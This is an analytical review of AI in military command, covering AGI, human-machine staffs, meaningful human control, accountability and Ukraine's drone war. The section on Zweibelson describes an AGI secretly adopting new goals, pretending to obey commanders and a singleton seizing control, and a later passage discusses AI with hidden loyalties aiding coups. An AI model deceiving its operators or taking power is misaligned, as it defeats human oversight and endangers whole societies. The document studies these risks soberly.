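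Scale sells the kind of system it recommends. The Washington Times (2025) reported that it won a Pentagon contract to bring AI agents into military planning, and the two main case studies in its paper are its own projects. ASDNews' *BAE and Scale AI Combine Forces to Bring Agentic AI to Defense* (2026) describes a later agreement to put Scale's technology into combat vehicles. Scale's director of agentic warfare also co-wrote a think-tank report on the subject, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* (Jensen and Strohmeyer), which the Pentagon's AI office paid for.

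This gives Scale a reason to exaggerate how ready its agents are and how urgently the Pentagon needs them. It may also have a reason to favor keeping commanders in charge, since they are its customers. Still, Scale executives Tadross and Jonker (2026) wrote in *Agentic Warfare* that "AI is unreliable without humans", a weakness that a seller of AI might be expected to leave out.

### A weapon that could turn on its owner

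Lacey assumes that AGI will do what its owner wants, and writes that superintelligent systems will probably fight much as an advanced AGI would if they "remain aligned". In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University Press, Ben Zweibelson (2026) thinks no strategist can rely on AGI to stay obedient. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which can do only what its designers built it to do, an AGI could choose new goals and hide the change from its operators.

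Zweibelson argues that existing strategic thought could not cope with such a weapon. Western theories of war, above all Carl von Clausewitz's, assume that states use armies to break an enemy's will to resist. An AGI might have no reason to fight that way. Zweibelson describes a "phantasmal war", in which an AGI uses faked media, financial collapse and untraceable cyberattacks to attack a society's shared sense of what is real. In one of his scenarios, China threatens to invade Taiwan in 2030, and almost overnight 80 percent of Taiwanese no longer want to resist. The only pattern outsiders can find is that those who still want to resist seem to make little use of computers or certain social media.

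Zweibelson also borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "singleton", a single AI that takes control of a society and then of civilisation. He expects such a system to try to eliminate any rival AGI. Like Mitre, he thinks the race to build AGI could itself start a war, and he adds that the first strike might be nuclear. He calls his approach "techno-eschatology", adapting a term that Anatol Rapoport used for theories in which history leads to one final battle. He suggests that people might never be able to wage war again after a war between AGIs.

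If Zweibelson is right, Lacey's officers could write an excellent commander's intent and give it to a system that only pretended to follow it. But most of his evidence is invented scenarios and other people's forecasts. His theory is also hard to disprove, because it describes wars that their victims may never notice. His practical advice is more familiar and includes export controls, tighter security at AI laboratories and a lead of at least a year or two over China. Zweibelson accepts that conventional thinking may still work while people are racing each other to build AGI, so his argument applies mostly to what happens afterwards.

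### Fast engagements and slow campaigns

How much a human pause slows an attack depends on how long the action itself takes. If a person takes time *h* to decide, the action takes time *p*, and the computing takes almost no time, the pause makes the whole cycle 1 + *h*/*p* times as long. A one-second cyberattack takes eleven times as long if someone spends ten seconds approving it. Kasapoğlu, in *Ukraine's Drone War*, calculates that a sea drone travelling at 30 knots takes about five hours to get from Odesa to Sevastopol. A ten-minute discussion before launch would make that attack only about 3 percent longer.

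Lacey could reply that small delays add up over thousands of decisions, but the total delay depends on what a person has to approve. His swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each target could approve all ten in five minutes and let the drones divide up the work, whereas approving each drone would take 83 hours. This wouldn't help against a missile seconds away, but it would help with many of the other attacks in his scenario.

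Fast engagements don't necessarily add up to a fast campaign either. Kasapoğlu, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, calls the fighting in Ukraine "hyperwar" because software and drones have made the kill chain so quick. Yet the war has lasted more than four years and still has trenches. He and Budnyk discuss why in the interview *Ukraine's Future as a Cornerstone of European Security*, where he says that technology "compresses military arithmetic; it does not abolish it", and that drones and missiles alone cannot force strategic concessions. Neither side has AGI, so the war can't refute Lacey, but it does show that two armies can both speed up their strikes without either winning quickly.

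An article in War on the Rocks argues that AI has greatly reduced the time it takes to draft a coherent campaign plan, but that commanders still have to decide what matters most and what to give up. Faster computing doesn't settle those choices. Johnson argues in *Automating the OODA Loop* that automating tactical decisions has strategic effects, which makes human involvement more important.

Lacey limits his claim to the early battles and admits that the loser might fight on, so his statement that a country with people on the loop "will lose" is too strong. His argument supports the claim that it would lose the opening battles, which might or might not decide the war.

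### Deciding before the fight

People can make many decisions about a battle before it begins. Sam White (2026), writing for the US Army War College, wants commanders to become "architects of restraint before the fight begins". They could limit where a swarm may go, what it may attack and how long it may operate. Crews already do something like this when they activate an air-defence system. It works fairly well there because the system only has to stop incoming missiles and aircraft.

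Lacey's own scheme depends on decisions made in advance, so he can hardly object to this. But some decisions are much harder to make in advance than others. An enemy might offer to surrender on the first afternoon, or threaten to use nuclear weapons unless the attack stopped. Lacey doesn't say who would answer. The commander's intent could contain instructions for both cases, but the people writing it would have to guess the circumstances years earlier.

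A person could also watch the battle and intervene only in an emergency. Lacey rejects this, but his argument is mainly about the disadvantages of slowing down, and a veto causes no delay unless somebody uses it. The veto might need a radio link that the enemy could jam, and the person holding it would not understand most of what was happening. But that person could still order a million drones to stop after hearing that the enemy government had agreed to a ceasefire.

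Humans may have less control over the decision to start a war than Lacey suggests. He wants a president to make that decision, but he also wants military systems to defend themselves without authorisation if the enemy attacks first. If software is used to determine whether an attack has begun, it could mistake a fault or an exercise for an attack and start a war without the president's decision. Lacey's worry about false alarms applies to this software at least as much as it does to people.

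### If AGI proves brittle

Lacey admits that AGI systems "may also prove brittle" and collapse when they meet something outside their training data. He uses this as a reason to keep a well-trained human force, but it is a bigger problem for his argument than he allows. By his definition, AGI does every cognitive task at least as well as people. Dealing with the unexpected is one of those tasks, so a system that collapsed when surprised wouldn't be AGI. An enemy would also have the most surprises ready for the opening battles, in which he wants people to have no part.

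A test described by Scale AI shows that much simpler software can be brittle. In 2020 the Pentagon's Joint AI Center tried using computer vision to spot intruders on security cameras. The software matched or beat human guards in bright daylight and full darkness but was much less useful at dawn and dusk. The center advised bases to halve the number of guards by day and at night, but to use as many as possible at dawn, at dusk and in bad weather, and to consider turning the software off at those times.

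An enemy who knew about that weakness would attack at dawn. In Lacey's war, that enemy would be fighting command agents that could send thousands of drones to the wrong place before anyone noticed. A human check is then worthwhile, even if it slows the fighting, when the chance of a serious error, multiplied by the share of errors a person would catch and by the damage they would do, is greater than the harm caused by the delay. Lacey's conclusion holds only if the chance of error is close to zero or people are nearly useless at catching errors, and his admission makes the first hard to assume.

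Peacetime testing could reveal some of the weaknesses, as it did with the cameras. But Lacey expects his systems to reprogram themselves throughout the first day of the war, so by evening both sides would be relying on software nobody had tested.

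## The view that commanders and AI systems will fight as a team

In the war Lacey describes, commanders finish their work before the first shot. Many officers and scholars think he misunderstands that work, since they see fast calculation as only a small part of it. SCSP's *Reimagining Command and Control* (2024), a paper from an American technology think tank, calls command the "essential human task in war". Its definition of command covers everything from designing an operation to coordinating violence in one place. Commanders have to use imagination, courage, empathy and morality to cope with fear and confusion.

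A list of human virtues is weak support for human-machine teams, though, because AGI as Lacey defines it would match people at every cognitive task, and imagination is probably one. Supporters need to explain why people would still have something to add, or why a person should decide even if people add nothing.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgement

The best-known reason comes from economics. *Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2022) treats machine learning as a technology that lowers the cost of statistical prediction. When something becomes cheaper, people buy more of what they use with it, as cheaper printers increase sales of ink. Armies use predictions together with data and judgement, so Goldfarb and Lindsay expect data and judgement to become more valuable.

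They split a decision into four parts, which Georgia Tech lists as data about a situation, a prediction from the data, a judgement about which action best fits one's goals and values, and the action itself. Suppose a brigade is holding a bridge that one of its battalions needs another hour to withdraw across. Software estimates a 20 percent chance that the enemy will seize the bridge intact in that hour. The commander can wait, or blow up the bridge now and strand the battalion.

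She should blow up the bridge if the chance of capture multiplied by the harm from losing the bridge intact is greater than the harm from stranding the battalion. With a 20% chance of capture, that means she should blow it up only if capture would be more than five times as bad as stranding the battalion. Better software would improve her estimate of the chance of capture, but she would still have to judge how much worse one outcome would be than the other.

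The estimate of *p* also depends on data, which the enemy will try to corrupt. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) notes that most of AI's impressive uses come from business, and that the conditions that made them possible may not hold in war. An online shop can learn from millions of similar sales, but the brigade may never have fought this enemy at a river. In an abstract reprinted in Mind Matters' *Study* (2022), Goldfarb and Lindsay predict that data and judgement will become targets, and that armies will grow more complex trying to manage both. They expect friction and controversy rather than "rapid robotic wars". In a passage quoted by OODA Loop, a technology and security site, they call the overall effect on decision-making "indeterminate".

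All this fits AGI less well than it fits software that predicts. A complement becomes more valuable only while it stays scarce, and AGI could make judgement abundant too. It might use the commander's past orders to predict how she would weigh the battalion against the bridge. An article published by CSIS forecasts that the line between machine prediction and human judgement will blur in roughly this way, but argues that human involvement will matter more as a result.

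Two parts of the argument still hold. Good data would stay scarce, because an AGI would lack any information that nobody had reported. The ratio of *C* to *S* depends on what the brigade's government wants from the war and what it is willing to lose, so somebody with authority has to decide it. Even a very capable system couldn't work it out from facts about the river. Lacey could reply that somebody can make this decision in peacetime. Goldfarb and Lindsay's case against him therefore depends on how often such decisions need changing once the fighting starts.

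### What headquarters and the front line each know

RAND's 2026 report on future warfare expects AI to make command neither wholly centralised nor wholly decentralised. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* explains that RAND thinks mission command will persist because armies lack information more than they lack thinking power. For example, a platoon at a bridge might see that a support is cracking, while divisional headquarters knows that a second enemy brigade is two hours away. Smarter computers would help both use what they know, but wouldn't tell either what the other knows. RAND therefore recommends, among other things, that the US military use AI in ways that take advantage of mission command.

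Good communications would narrow the gap, but *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to presume that most future operations will have poor connectivity or none. AI could make better use of the information that does get through. *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* suggests that AI could gather scattered information for commanders at every level. It cites work by Witt and Matei at Purdue University, who see managing unequal information as central to mission command. NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, notes an older trade-off in which centralised command leaves "less certainty at the bottom", while decentralised command works only if headquarters accepts more uncertainty itself.

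RAND argues convincingly about where decisions will be made but says much less about who will make them. Lacey's scheme already has command agents at several levels, and an agent travelling with the drones would have local information too. RAND's argument supports a role for people only where they know things that no sensor records. A captain may know that his company is close to exhaustion, or that he promised the village mayor an hour's warning before any shelling. Software could use those facts if someone typed them in, but soldiers under fire are unlikely to do so.

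### Three designs for a staff

Most armies still organise their staffs much as Napoleon did, with separate sections for personnel, intelligence, operations, logistics and so on. Each section handles one part of the information and passes its conclusions to the commander. *Rethink Napoleonic Staff* (Jensen and Strohmeyer, 2025), a Pentagon-funded study co-written by a Scale AI director, calls this arrangement too slow and proposes three replacements.

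The *Networked Staff* keeps the sections but shrinks them and gives each its own AI agent. A small intelligence team works with its agent on what the enemy might do. The results go straight to the artillery section's agent, which picks areas to target and checks them against the ammunition in stock. People review the agents' conclusions before they reach the commander, who makes the decision. Jensen and Strohmeyer admit that this review could slow things down, and that the system could break if the links between agents fail.

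In the *Relational Staff*, several clusters of agents each write a complete plan within seconds, without human staff overseeing the steps. A "switcher", probably the commander, compares the plans and chooses one. One cluster might propose channelling the attackers into a killing ground, while another proposes shelling them before they set off. The commander could give the clusters a personal library of history and doctrine that shows how she likes to fight, which is close to having software learn her judgement. People make fewer decisions than in the Networked Staff, but each one matters more. The few trained switchers would also be obvious targets for assassination or blackmail.

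The *Adaptive Staff* organizes work by the steps of planning, execution and assessment instead of by subject. A small staff develops a plan with a planning agent. Operations agents then keep adjusting the plan as supplies, readiness and enemy movements change, and send updated options back to the commander. People set the direction at the start and can change it at any point, but agents make many of the adjustments in between. The most important question about this design is how many of these adjustments a human would need to approve, and Jensen and Strohmeyer don't give a general rule.

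The study concludes that the Adaptive Staff is best, but the evidence is thin. The researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to assess the three designs against a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and an amphibious landing. Officers then discussed the answers in three workshops of about ten people each. The study calls its results "only illustrative". Language models can identify the single point of failure in a staff with one switcher, but they can't show how tired officers would behave on the third night of a landing.

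Richards and Arrington (2026), in *The Machine Staff*, want to test alternative staffs at a real headquarters first. They would use AI to shrink the part of a headquarters that produces information and leave largely intact the part that coordinates it and answers for the result. They would begin with the running estimate, in which each section keeps an up-to-date assessment of its own area. The Pentagon's Agent Network, launched in June 2026, already follows a similar division. It scans intelligence and operational systems and gives commanders options within seconds, but people still select the targets. Richards and Arrington also warn against cutting too many staff, because spare people help a headquarters survive a broken network or the loss of a section chief.

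### Centaurs and a single operating system

Paul Scharre's version of human-machine teaming concerns weapons more than military staffs. He borrowed the term "centaur" from a form of chess in which a person and a computer play as one side. In his account, a human can do three jobs in an attack. The *essential operator* does whatever the weapon can't do by itself, such as guiding it to the target. The *moral agent* decides beforehand whether the attack is justified. The *fail-safe* watches the attack and stops it if the weapon malfunctions or circumstances change.

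As software improves, it takes over the human jobs of operator, moral agent and fail-safe at different rates. A drone that can steer itself no longer needs an operator, but a person may still have to decide whether to attack, as the moral agent, and whether to stop, as the fail-safe. The fail-safe also needs a working link and enough time to react. Scharre (2024), in *Four Battlegrounds for Artificial Intelligence*, notes that both sides in Ukraine jam such links, so the decision to attack may be the last one a person makes.

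Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026) describes a plan by Danylo Tsvok, who heads the AI centre at Ukraine's defence ministry, for a single operating system that would combine weapons and data and recommend decisions at every level, from front-line units to strategic command. Human commanders would receive the recommendations, and Ukraine's principle is to keep a human in the loop on combat decisions. Tsvok expects a "war of operating systems" with Russia within three to five years if the war continues. He told AP (2026) that AI helps Ukraine hold territory against a larger enemy, although full integration may be several years away. He also said that the aim was efficiency on the battlefield, not "100% autonomy".

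Part of this is already being tested. Компьютерное Обозрение (2026), a Ukrainian computing magazine, reports that several combat units are trying SPECTR, a platform from Tsvok's centre that looks for patterns in combat data, predicts enemy actions and recommends plans to staffs. The centre intends it to run inside existing military systems and also on local devices, which might let a unit keep using it after losing contact with headquarters.

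A single system would make mission command somewhat harder to maintain. If it advises a brigade and all its battalions, its advice to each may depend on the others accepting theirs. A battalion commander could still say no, but she would need a very good reason because refusing would disrupt everyone else's plan. Recommendations could then work much like orders from the centre, even though a person had approved each one.

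### A brigade at a river crossing

To see how the work might divide, go back to the brigade and suppose that its orders have just arrived. It must hold the bridge for 36 hours so that the battalion can withdraw. There is a ford downstream and a village on the near bank. A staff that followed these proposals could share the tasks like this:

| When | What the software does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
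| Orders arrive | Drafts several defensive plans and checks them against fuel, ammunition and terrain | The commander asks why the crossing matters and says what she would sacrifice to keep it |
| Before the attack | Simulates each plan and lists what would make it fail | She picks a plan, sets limits on fire near the village and names who may blow up the bridge |
| Enemy approaches | Tracks vehicles, suggests what they are doing and matches guns to targets | Intelligence officers test the suggestions; an officer approves each target |
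| Missiles fly at the bridge | Fires interceptors within limits set earlier | An officer watches and can stop the firing |
| Headquarters loses contact | Keeps advising from local data | The captain at the bridge acts on the commander's intent |
| The situation changes | Estimates the cost of staying, leaving or destroying the bridge | The commander chooses, or asks her superiors if the purpose itself has changed |

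The third row probably needs the closest cooperation. In *Fighting with Data*, a US Army War College monograph, Pfaff (2026) imagines software that notices a group of armoured vehicles too spread out for a defence and too irregular for an attack. Soldiers suspect a feint, or an attempt to protect something valuable such as air defences, and tell the software to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit either explanation. At the river, the answer might determine whether the brigade's reserve stays put or moves to the ford. The software finds the odd pattern and searches for evidence, while people decide which explanations to pursue and how much to risk on one of them.

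Pfaff describes this as a shift from assembling the picture to interpreting it. He also explains why trust in a planning system is harder to earn than trust in software that recognises tanks. An operator can look at an image and see whether it contains a tank, but nobody can check in advance whether a plan will work. The result can also be misleading, because the brigade may lose the bridge despite having the best available plan, or hold it because the enemy made a mistake.

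The same problem applies to plans written by people. An experienced commander who rejects the software's plan can't prove that she is right either, and Pfaff warns that relying on experience can reinforce her biases. So the difficulty of checking a plan doesn't by itself favor human planners. Having the software show its assumptions would help, because the captain at the bridge can often check those, such as whether the ford is really too deep for tanks.

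Each type of staff can fail in a different way. If jamming cuts the Networked Staff's internal links, its artillery agent may keep planning to shell a road that the enemy has left. If a strike kills the Relational Staff's commander, clusters of agents may keep producing plans with nobody qualified to choose between them. The Adaptive Staff depends on feedback, so false reports could lead it to turn a sound plan into a bad one. In each case the brigade would need officers who could take over with a map and a radio, and a smaller staff would have fewer of them.

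### If the human share keeps shrinking

Critics of the team view can point out that each generation of software takes over work that the last one left to people. According to Pfaff, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps now coordinates its artillery and other fires with 20 people, significantly fewer than the same work took during the Iraq War. Richards and Arrington describe a 2025 test in which software produced workable plans faster and more often than human planners, although a vendor had cleaned up the software's data first. Even Tsvok told Reuters that AI could eventually become faster than people, who would then slow decisions down. Military Strategy Magazine mentions speculation that commanders may become the agents of AI systems, carrying out strategies that work but that they can't understand.

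Supporters of the team view reply that however good the software gets, people will still have to take responsibility for what happens and decide the war's political purpose. If shells hit the village, its people and the brigade's own government will want to know who allowed it, and blaming the planning agent won't satisfy them. Halfway through the 36 hours, an ally might threaten to leave the war if the village burns. Better planning software would help the commander respond, but the government would still have to decide what the war was for.

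This is a good reply to the claim that AGI would make commanders unnecessary, but it doesn't show that commanders would contribute much to the fighting. A commander who approves a plan after thirty seconds is fully responsible for it but has probably done nothing to improve it. Lacey also leaves war aims to people, and his officers could accept responsibility for a commander's intent written months earlier. He and the supporters of teams disagree mainly about whether people can usefully change the purpose and limits of an operation during it. People probably could at the river, unlike in Lacey's opening battles, because 36 hours is long enough to think and ask for new orders.

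Many officers also learn judgement by doing the laborious staff work that software would take over, and Jensen and Strohmeyer concede that using AI agents risks losing the value of going through the planning process. *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) warns that many untrained users treat models as a substitute for critical thinking, and that even a smart model cannot make up for a lazy user. If captains stop writing estimates now, the colonels of the 2040s may be legally in charge of systems whose mistakes they have never learned to recognise. Armies could have junior officers draft some plans without software, much as pilots still practise landing by hand, though this would use some of the time the software saves.

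## The view that a person must decide each use of force

Supporters of human-machine teams want people to stay in command of a battle, but many would let software pick individual targets within limits that officers set beforehand. Humanitarian lawyers, campaigners and some philosophers want a person to choose each target too. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) promotes the law of war. In *ICRC president*, a statement to the UN Security Council, its head, Spoljaric (2026), opposed any weapon that would put the fighting "beyond the limits of human control".

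Four arguments support this view, and its supporters often make several at once. The arguments are easier to judge separately because they are about protecting different people and would justify different rules.

### The legal argument

The law of war places three duties on an attacker. *Distinction* means attacking only combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack that the attacker should expect to harm civilians excessively compared with the military advantage. *Precaution* means doing everything feasible to verify the target, to spare civilians and to call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. The ICRC argues in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that all three require a person to judge the particular situation. An autonomous weapon only compares what its sensors detect with a general "target profile",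 such as the shape or heat of a type of tank.

Surrender can be hard to recognize. To a sensor, a soldier putting down his rifle to raise his hands may look much like one about to shoulder it and fire. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since Belgium and France treat it as surrender while Canada and the United States treat it as an offer to talk. Civilians can be just as hard to classify. Two thefts of guns from a military base might look identical from the air, but a civilian who steals for personal gain keeps legal protection from attack, while one who steals to help the enemy loses it for as long as the theft lasts.

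Objects are easier to identify as lawful targets, provided they are military by nature. A weapon that detects one type of enemy submarine by its sound is unlikely to attack a merchant ship. But a utility truck that soldiers have borrowed looks like a truck carrying a fleeing family, and the borrowed truck stops being a lawful target once the soldiers give it back.

Whoever activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, when or where. The ICRC therefore wants that person to make sure in advance that any strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active. An officer could probably do this for ten minutes over an empty stretch of sea, but not for a day over a city.

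This is a serious problem for Lacey's plan to fight from a commander's intent written in peacetime. The ICRC holds that instructions given before an attack are not a sufficient precaution by themselves, because the attacker must keep gathering information where feasible and cancel the attack if the facts change. It also thinks that a weapon whose software keeps learning after activation would probably be unlawful in itself, because nobody could predict its effects. This view also counts against Lacey's plan, because he expects his systems to reprogram themselves throughout the first day.

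The ICRC doesn't ask for a person to approve every strike. It wants a treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people. Other autonomous weapons would be allowed against objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, for a limited time and under supervision. A warship's gun could still shoot down missiles by itself. The ICRC's paper doesn't cover software that only proposes targets.

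### Meaningful human control

Campaigners usually call what they want "meaningful human control". Article 36, a British group that did much to popularise the phrase, also argued in *Targeting people* (2019) for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. States have not agreed on a definition, but the ICRC's requirements suggest one. A person has meaningful human control over a strike if three conditions hold:

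- *Knowledge.* The person understands what the sensors detect, what else nearby could trigger the weapon, and how bad weather or an enemy's tricks could fool it.
- *Time.* The person can notice a change, such as a bus pulling up beside the target, and react before impact.
- *Power.* The person has a working way to stop the strike and the authority to use it. If the weapon can't offer this, the ICRC wants it to destroy or disable itself once it no longer serves its purpose.

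A strike can meet some of these conditions and fail others. At Borysivka, Lipa knew his target but lost the power to stop the strike when the link failed. An officer who approves targets from a list at 30 seconds each can stop any strike but may know very little about the target. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* describes the underlying problem as the distance in time, space and understanding between a decision to use force and its consequences.

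Gunners can't recall an artillery shell once they fire it, so a rule that required all three conditions until impact would ban most artillery. A workable rule would have to limit how long a weapon may go without control. A shell is usually in the air for a minute or so, and not much changes around the target in that time. A drone that searches for an hour is much harder to justify because more can change before it strikes.

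### Arkin's reply

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, has argued for years that machines might eventually obey the law of war better than soldiers do. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can wait for more certainty before firing, while a frightened soldier may shoot first. It would not act out of revenge, and it could report crimes that soldiers might cover up. To support his low opinion of human conduct, Arkin cited a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, in which fewer than half agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. He did not claim that the robots of the time could do better. The idea still has supporters. *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos*, a 2026 report in the Uruguayan newspaper El País, mentions experts who consider AI weapons safer.

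Arkin's comparison works best at a checkpoint, where a soldier has two seconds to decide whether a speeding car contains a bomb. It works less well for drones, because a pilot several kilometres away isn't in danger from the person on the screen and may lose only a cheap drone by holding fire. Much of the restraint Arkin wants from robots comes from taking the soldier out of danger, which remote control already does.

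Accuracy per strike is also the wrong measure, because it leaves out how many strikes an army carries out. If software halved the number of civilians killed per strike but let an army strike three times as often, civilian deaths would rise by half.

Still, Arkin is right that human judgement has to be compared with the performance of machines. The ICRC shows that machines would have difficulty recognising surrender, but not how often soldiers recognise it. The legal argument therefore depends on evidence that could change as the software improves.

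### The accountability argument

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, 19, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48, as they ran for shelter in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), these were the first civilian deaths Ukraine had documented from a drone with experimental autonomous targeting. The operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, and it flew without a link to them. It failed to clear a building and exploded near the three people.

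In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) asks of deaths caused by an autonomous weapon, "Who intended those deaths?" The operators had chosen a category of target rather than a specific victim. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so he thinks prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody is watching. Proof is also difficult, because if a drone is jammed behind enemy lines, investigators may never learn what it saw or was trying to hit.

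The legal scholar Michael Schmitt has made the usual reply, that the people who deploy a weapon remain responsible for what it does because they chose to launch it and had to take precautions first. The Zaporizhzhia strike partly supports him. In *Faster, not wiser*, Moffett (2026) considers it likely that treating all fuel canisters as targets amounts to a war crime, and somebody made that choice. The deaths, however, seem to have resulted from a flying error. A shell that falls short also kills people whom nobody selected, but lawyers usually still attribute the shot to the people who fired it.

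But a commander can be responsible in principle and still be impossible to convict. Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants new obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that build them. States could also make it a crime to launch a weapon without being able to predict its effects. Prosecutors would then only have to prove what the commander knew at launch, which is much easier than proving what the drone's sensors detected.

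Any of these changes would narrow the gap without requiring a person to approve each strike. Requiring approval could even lead to blaming the wrong person. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, argues that operators are under constant pressure to defer to the speed and authority of AI. If the system left an operator little choice but to click "approve", a court could still convict him while his commander and the software company escaped blame.

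### The dignity argument

An armed soldier who hasn't surrendered is a lawful target, so a perfectly accurate machine could kill him without breaking the rules on distinction. The dignity argument applies to him as well as to civilians. In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued that machines lack morality and mortality, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, someone who kills should at least be able to understand what a life is and have to live with having taken one, and software that matches a heat signature to a profile can do neither.

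While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell had a clear shot at an enemy soldier who was running along a parapet, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell didn't fire, though the law would have allowed it. Nothing about the man's state would have stopped a machine that targeted enemy soldiers. Soldiers rarely face such a choice, and many would have fired, but the man had a chance of mercy because a person was deciding whether to shoot him.

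Owuamanam (2026), a Jesuit who has done humanitarian work in the Global South, adds a concern about fairness in *The machines must not choose who dies*. He warns that automated weapons will most harm people who can neither build nor resist them. The concern is reasonable, although it applies to most expensive weapons.

Remote artillery is impersonal too. A gunner who fires at map coordinates may never learn whom he killed, and he couldn't have seen anything about them that might have made him hold his fire. Supporters of the dignity argument can answer that somebody at least decided to shell that place at that time, whereas nobody decides to kill the particular person an autonomous weapon finds. This difference is real, but it is small when a battery shells a whole wood because the enemy might be in it.

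Landmines are a closer parallel to autonomous weapons, because the victim sets them off. The ICRC regards them as rudimentary autonomous weapons. In 1997 most states agreed to ban mines that a person triggers but left anti-vehicle mines legal, which set a precedent for protecting people more strongly than objects. But the main reason for the ban was that mines kill indiscriminately, so banning accurate weapons for the sake of dignity would go further than that precedent.

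If Arkin is right, such a ban would also mean that some bystanders die because a person made a mistake that a machine would have avoided. Bystanders have dignity too, and anyone who wants the ban on grounds of dignity alone has to accept some of those deaths.

### The refusal argument

Soldiers can refuse orders, and a leader who wants to seize power illegally needs many of them to obey. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check. If machines do the work of soldiers and officials, a small group could take over a country without persuading anyone else to help. The machines might be openly loyal to one leader, or someone might have secretly built in that loyalty.

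During the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but his superiors replaced him and the army went in. Refusal works best when many people refuse at once. In a force of 10,000 soldiers, any of them might refuse, but at the ratio in DARPA's finding, one person to 110 drones, about 90 people could control 10,000 drones, and a plotter could choose all 90 for their loyalty.

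Requiring a human in the loop would therefore do little by itself to prevent a coup, because one general loyal to the coup's leaders could approve every strike and still satisfy the rule. Under the refusal argument, many people would need independent authority, and some of them would need to be able to stop an operation against their commander's wishes. The argument also applies to unarmed systems, such as software that moves troops or cuts off communications.

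Machines could also be built to refuse orders. Davidson and his co-authors recommend AI systems that obey the law and won't help with a coup, along with checks for hidden loyalties. Such machines might be more reliable than soldiers, because officers couldn't frighten them or offer them promotion. But letting machines refuse orders conflicts with the ICRC's wish for weapons that people can always stop. A drone that can disobey its commander may do so for bad reasons, and during a coup each side would claim to be the lawful government.

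### Ukraine's appeal to survival

A country fighting for its existence may think it can't keep to any of these scruples. "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," Hoskins told UNITED24 Media in *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, and he expects humanitarian law always to clash with this to some extent. The drone engineer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says Ukraine has already used ten drones with no human link to kill Russian soldiers near Bakhmut. His account is the only evidence for those deaths. The defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require people to verify targets.

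Hoskins describes what states do, which is different from what the law allows. The law of war applies equally to the country that started a war and the country defending itself. The nearest thing to an exception is the International Court of Justice's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, in which the judges could not decide whether using them would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Even that opinion concerned a last resort, whereas an army might use autonomous drones every day.

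The appeal to survival also justifies only as much autonomy as a country needs to survive. If a pilot can choose the target and leave the last few seconds to terminal guidance, Ukraine gains much of the military benefit without letting software choose whom to kill. The appeal is more convincing where jamming prevents the pilot from choosing the target. But Russia could make the same appeal, and Ukrainian civilians would then have less protection from drones like the one in Zaporizhzhia.

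The appeal to survival is a better answer to the refusal argument than to the legal argument. A government facing conquest this year may reasonably accept a higher risk of a coup in ten years. But the rules on distinction and proportionality already take military need into account, so a commander who cites survival as a reason to escape them is counting military need twice.

### If AGI judged better than any officer

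If an AGI could recognise surrender, estimate civilian harm and weigh military advantage better than any officer, the legal argument would be much weaker. The ICRC's examples show the weakness of target profiles, but an AGI could consider the whole situation. The law would still place its duties on people, and the ICRC insists that they can't pass those duties to a machine, but states could change the law. The duty of precaution might even favour using the machine, because attackers must choose the feasible means that harms the fewest civilians.

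Accountability would matter less often because fewer strikes would be unlawful. After an unlawful strike, the victims' families would still face the same problem unless states had changed the law. A commander could also truthfully say that trusting the AGI had been the most careful choice available.

The dignity argument would still hold, since it never depended on accuracy. But the better the machine was, the more people would die because a human had to decide. If the AGI seemed to understand what a life is, supporters of the argument would also have to explain what was missing. They could follow Heyns and reply that it would have no life of its own to lose.

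Better judgement in AGI would strengthen the refusal argument, because a government would need fewer soldiers as the AGI became more capable, and skill at choosing lawful targets does not determine whose orders a system will follow. Its designers might teach it to recognise and refuse unlawful orders, but someone planning a coup would then need to win over only the few engineers who could change that instruction, whereas earlier plotters needed the cooperation of thousands of soldiers.

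## Does the battlefield push the human out of the loop? Drones in Ukraine

A rule that a person must decide each use of force depends on that person being able to communicate with the weapon. In Ukraine, jammers often cut the radio link between drones and their pilots during the last part of a flight. The Ukrainian army also has too few soldiers to give every machine its own operator. Both problems are reasons to give drones more autonomy, but they affect different parts of an attack.

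### Jamming near the target

Kateryna Bondar's March 2025 study for CSIS describes two Russian methods of jamming. Large stations disrupt links over wide areas, while portable jammers protect a single vehicle or position to a range of about 200 or 300 metres. Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too.

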